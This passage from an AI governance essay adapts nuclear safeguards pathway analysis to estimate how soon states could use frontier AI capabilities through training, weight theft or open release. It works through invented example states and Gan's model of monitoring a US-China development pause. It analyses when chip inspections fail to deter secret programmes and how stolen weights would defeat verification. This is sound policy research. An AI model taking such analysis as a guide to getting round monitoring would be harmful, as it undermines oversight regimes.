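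If a state has no enrichment plant, the analyst removes the lines for misusing one but keeps the lines for a secret plant, which stay in for every state. In an AI version, the analyst could remove the training route for a state with very few chips and keep the routes through theft and open release.

Inspectors do this routinely. *PATHFINDER* (2026), by Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, most of whom work at the IAEA, describes software that helps inspectors set a coverage goal for each path and work out how often they need to check each step.

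In both fields, the hard part is estimating how likely inspectors are to miss secret activity. Listner and colleagues say that analysts can estimate this fairly well for diversions from a declared plant, but had long thought it impossible for secret plants and secret imports, where the evidence could be anywhere in the world. The simplest of the methods they suggest assumes that a full effort would miss 10% of cases, as it does in declared plants, but they admit that this can hardly be checked. A stolen model is like a secret import, because most of the evidence is on the victim's network rather than in the country that an inspector would visit.

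### A measure that includes every route

If the times for all the routes were known, latency to first use would be simple:

> time to first use = the shortest of (training time, theft time, release time) + setup time

Suppose a state with 10,000 H100s wants a capability that a closed model gained a month ago. Training its own model would take about four years, and its hackers would need ten months to steal the weights. At the usual lag, an open model with the capability would be released in three to six months. If setup takes a week, the state's latency is three to six months plus a week, and neither its chips nor its hackers affect it.

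The other two aims need different formulas. Use at scale requires both the weights and enough chips to run many copies, so the state has to wait for whichever comes later:

> time to use at scale = the longer of (time to get the weights, time to get enough chips) + setup time

A state that acquires finished weights can use the model once it has both the weights and enough chips to run it, so it waits only for whichever it lacks. The training-interval formula gives the time to its next model, after subtracting any training work already done in the acquired weights.

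In practice nobody knows when a theft will succeed or a developer will publish, so it makes more sense to ask how likely the state is to have the model by a certain date. If the routes are independent, the state fails only if every one of them fails:

> chance of first use by the date = 1 − (1 − *p*_train) × (1 − *p*_theft) × (1 − *p*_release)

Each *p* is the chance that the route delivers the weights early enough to leave time for setup. If a state can't finish a training run by the date but has a 10% chance of stealing the weights and a 60% chance of being able to download them, its chance of getting them in time is 1 − 1 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.64, while an inspector who looked only at chips would have estimated zero.

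### Three invented states

The three states in this example and their probabilities are made up to show how the measure works. The deadline is one year, and the capability so far exists only in closed models.

Landlord rents its 100,000 H100s to foreign companies and has never trained a large model. Builder has 10,000 H100s and a good research team. It would need four years to train the model from scratch, or about 16 months if distillation cut the work to a third. Hacker has 500 H100s and one of the world's best intelligence services.

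| State | H100s | Training | Theft | Open release | Chance of first use within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Builder | 10,000 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Hacker | 500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Landlord has the largest chip stock and Hacker by far the smallest, but Hacker has the highest chance of first use and Builder has the lowest. Builder could triple its chips without changing its result, because training from scratch would still take 482 days.

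Some parts of the ranking are more sensitive to the inputs than others. Hacker drops below Landlord if its chance of a successful theft is under about a third, and nobody outside an intelligence service could say with confidence whether it is. But Hacker stays ahead of Builder as long as it is more likely to succeed at theft, even though Builder has twenty times as many chips.

All three states have at least a 60% chance because any of them can download a published model. Hacker would again rank last if they were compared on their ability to train a successor.

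### When the routes are related

The formula assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. Labs might keep their best models internal and guard them much more closely, which would make both theft and open release less likely. The prospect of one route can also make another less likely. A state that expects to download a model soon has little reason to risk a theft, so it might try one only if the expected release doesn't happen.

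Even without assuming independence, the combined chance is at least that of the best single route and at most the sum of the chances of all the routes. For the state with chances of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, that gives a range of 0.6 to 0.7, so assuming independence makes little difference. Builder's range is even narrower, from 0.6 to 0.62. Landlord's runs from 0.6 to 0.95 and Hacker's from 0.6 to 1. All three states are tied at the bottom of these ranges, because there theft and training succeed only when the state could have downloaded the model anyway.

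Links between routes therefore matter most when a state has two good routes. An analyst can account for this by building the estimate from scenarios, such as one in which labs keep publishing and one in which they stop, and giving each route its own probability in each scenario.

### Gan's model of a pause

Chip counts matter most in proposals to pause AI development. In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training happens only in audited clusters. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much time one country would have to respond if the other secretly broke such an agreement.

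The model has a leader and a follower, which starts six months behind. The follower's progress has two sources:

> follower's progress per month = own research + 10.6% of the capability gap

The first term grows with the follower's computing power and with the ability of its own models, which help with research. Computing power doubles every six months, but this doubles research capacity only once a year because the model assumes diminishing returns to computing. The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader.

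At the start, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the gap shrinks, and so does diffusion. The follower has to make the last of its progress mostly through its own research, which is slow, so it needs 12 months to catch up even though it starts six months behind.

If both sides respect a pause, neither improves its models and the gap stays the same. But both keep adding chips, so a secret programme goes faster the later it starts. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months if it starts when the pause begins to 8.61 months if it starts at month 12 and 5.74 months if it starts at month 24.

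Gan then asks when monitoring can make cheating unattractive. Inspectors need some chance of discovering a secret programme before it catches up, so a shorter catch-up time requires more intensive and expensive monitoring. In the main example, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and monitoring then costs more than the countries would gain from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start.

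Gan stresses that the calibration is illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and the 81% is the value that makes the model fit them. In a simpler version, lengthening the lag from four to eight months lowers the diffusion share from 94% to 58%. The values that the two governments are assumed to place on survival and control are not based on evidence. Month 18.9 is therefore too uncertain to plan a treaty around, but the direction of the result seems solid, because more chips make a secret training run faster.

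This is partly an argument for counting chips, because an inspector who only compared the two countries' AI models would see no change for two years while the time to respond fell by half. But the model suggests that chips aren't the best thing to restrict. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which stands in for limits on hardware, lengthens its catch-up time by 1.3 months, compared with 2.9 months for halving diffusion, which stands in for better security around research ideas.

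### What a theft would do to the response window

Gan's paper doesn't mention the theft of weights. The most similar process in its model is diffusion, which closes about a tenth of the gap to the leader each month, whereas a thief who copied the leader's best AI model would close the whole gap at once. We can still use the paper's equations to work out the effects of such a theft.

With no gap left, the catch-up time and the response window are both zero. The monitoring the agreement needs is inversely proportional to the window, so it becomes infinite, and no affordable inspection could deter the theft. Even if the theft took three months and inspectors might spot it at any point, they would need about 2.3 times as much monitoring as the two countries would pay for. They would also have to monitor the leader's networks, because an audit of the follower's data centers would find no training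 run.

A less complete theft would do less damage. In the constant-speed version of the model, with a six-month lag, stolen AI weights that closed half of the gap would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. The time falls by less than half because diffusion would have covered the early part of the gap quickly anyway.

The zero window depends on Gan's assumption that the leader loses its position when the follower passes the leader's frozen model. That makes sense if an advantage in current models is valuable in itself, for example for hacking or weapons design. But a thief with the leader's model is only level with the leader, and might need a large lead to gain anything decisive. Gan considers this possibility for two equally capable countries and, in one case, counts a lead as decisive when it equals the progress the leader would make in 12 months at full speed.

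The same method works for a thief. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at 0.131 of the leader's full pace, and a thief who is level with the leader gets nothing more from diffusion. If the leader stays paused throughout, this gives the following times in months:

| Month of the pause when the secret programme starts | Catching up without theft | Decisive lead without theft | Decisive lead after theft | Decisive lead after theft, with the leader's computing power |
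|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 39 | 37 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 29 | 27 | 7.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 21 | 18 | 3.9 |

Stealing the weights lets the follower catch up with the leader 12 months sooner, but reach a decisive lead only about two months sooner. Most of the work towards a decisive lead is new research, which the follower does slowly. With the leader's computing power, the follower would reach that lead in 12 months instead of 37. The follower's chip stock is therefore almost useless for estimating how soon it could use the leader's model, but very useful for estimating how soon it could surpass that model.

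How reassuring this is depends on the length of the pause. The pause in Gan's example lasts 36 months, so the leader would resume training before the thief got that far. Plan A's pause lasts five years, which would give the thief more than enough time. These figures also depend on all of the calibration's guesses, including the guess that the follower's research is as weak as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power.

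### A pause keeps stolen weights valuable

Stolen weights normally fall behind within months as better models come out. During a pause, a stolen copy of the best model would still be the best years later, so the thief would gain much more from a single theft.

A state that stole a model could also run more copies of it over time. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a state that could run 1,000 copies at the start of the pause could run 16,000 two years later, without training anything. Inspectors who counted chips would see the increase, but they couldn't easily tell which model the chips were running.

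A pause would also change which routes matter. If every state complied, none could train a new model, and open models would stop improving. A state that lacked a capability found only in closed models would then have to steal a model that had it, unless a developer published one. With the same invented inputs as before, Hacker's chance of first use within a year would be 0.50, Landlord's 0.05 and Builder's 0.02. Landlord's 100,000 chips would no longer help it unless it broke the pause.

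The risk also builds up over the years. If the chance of a successful theft were 10% a year and each year were independent, the chance of at least one theft during a five-year pause would be 41%. Even a model stolen at the start of the pause would still matter at the end, whereas most models stolen over an ordinary five years would be obsolete by then.

A pause would also help developers, who would have one fixed set of weights to protect and more time to protect it. Plan A's pause would start in 2035, at least six years after the SL5 Task Force hopes to have its strongest protections ready. But better security can't recover a stolen copy, and a state that expected a pause would have a strong reason to steal the best model just before the pause began.
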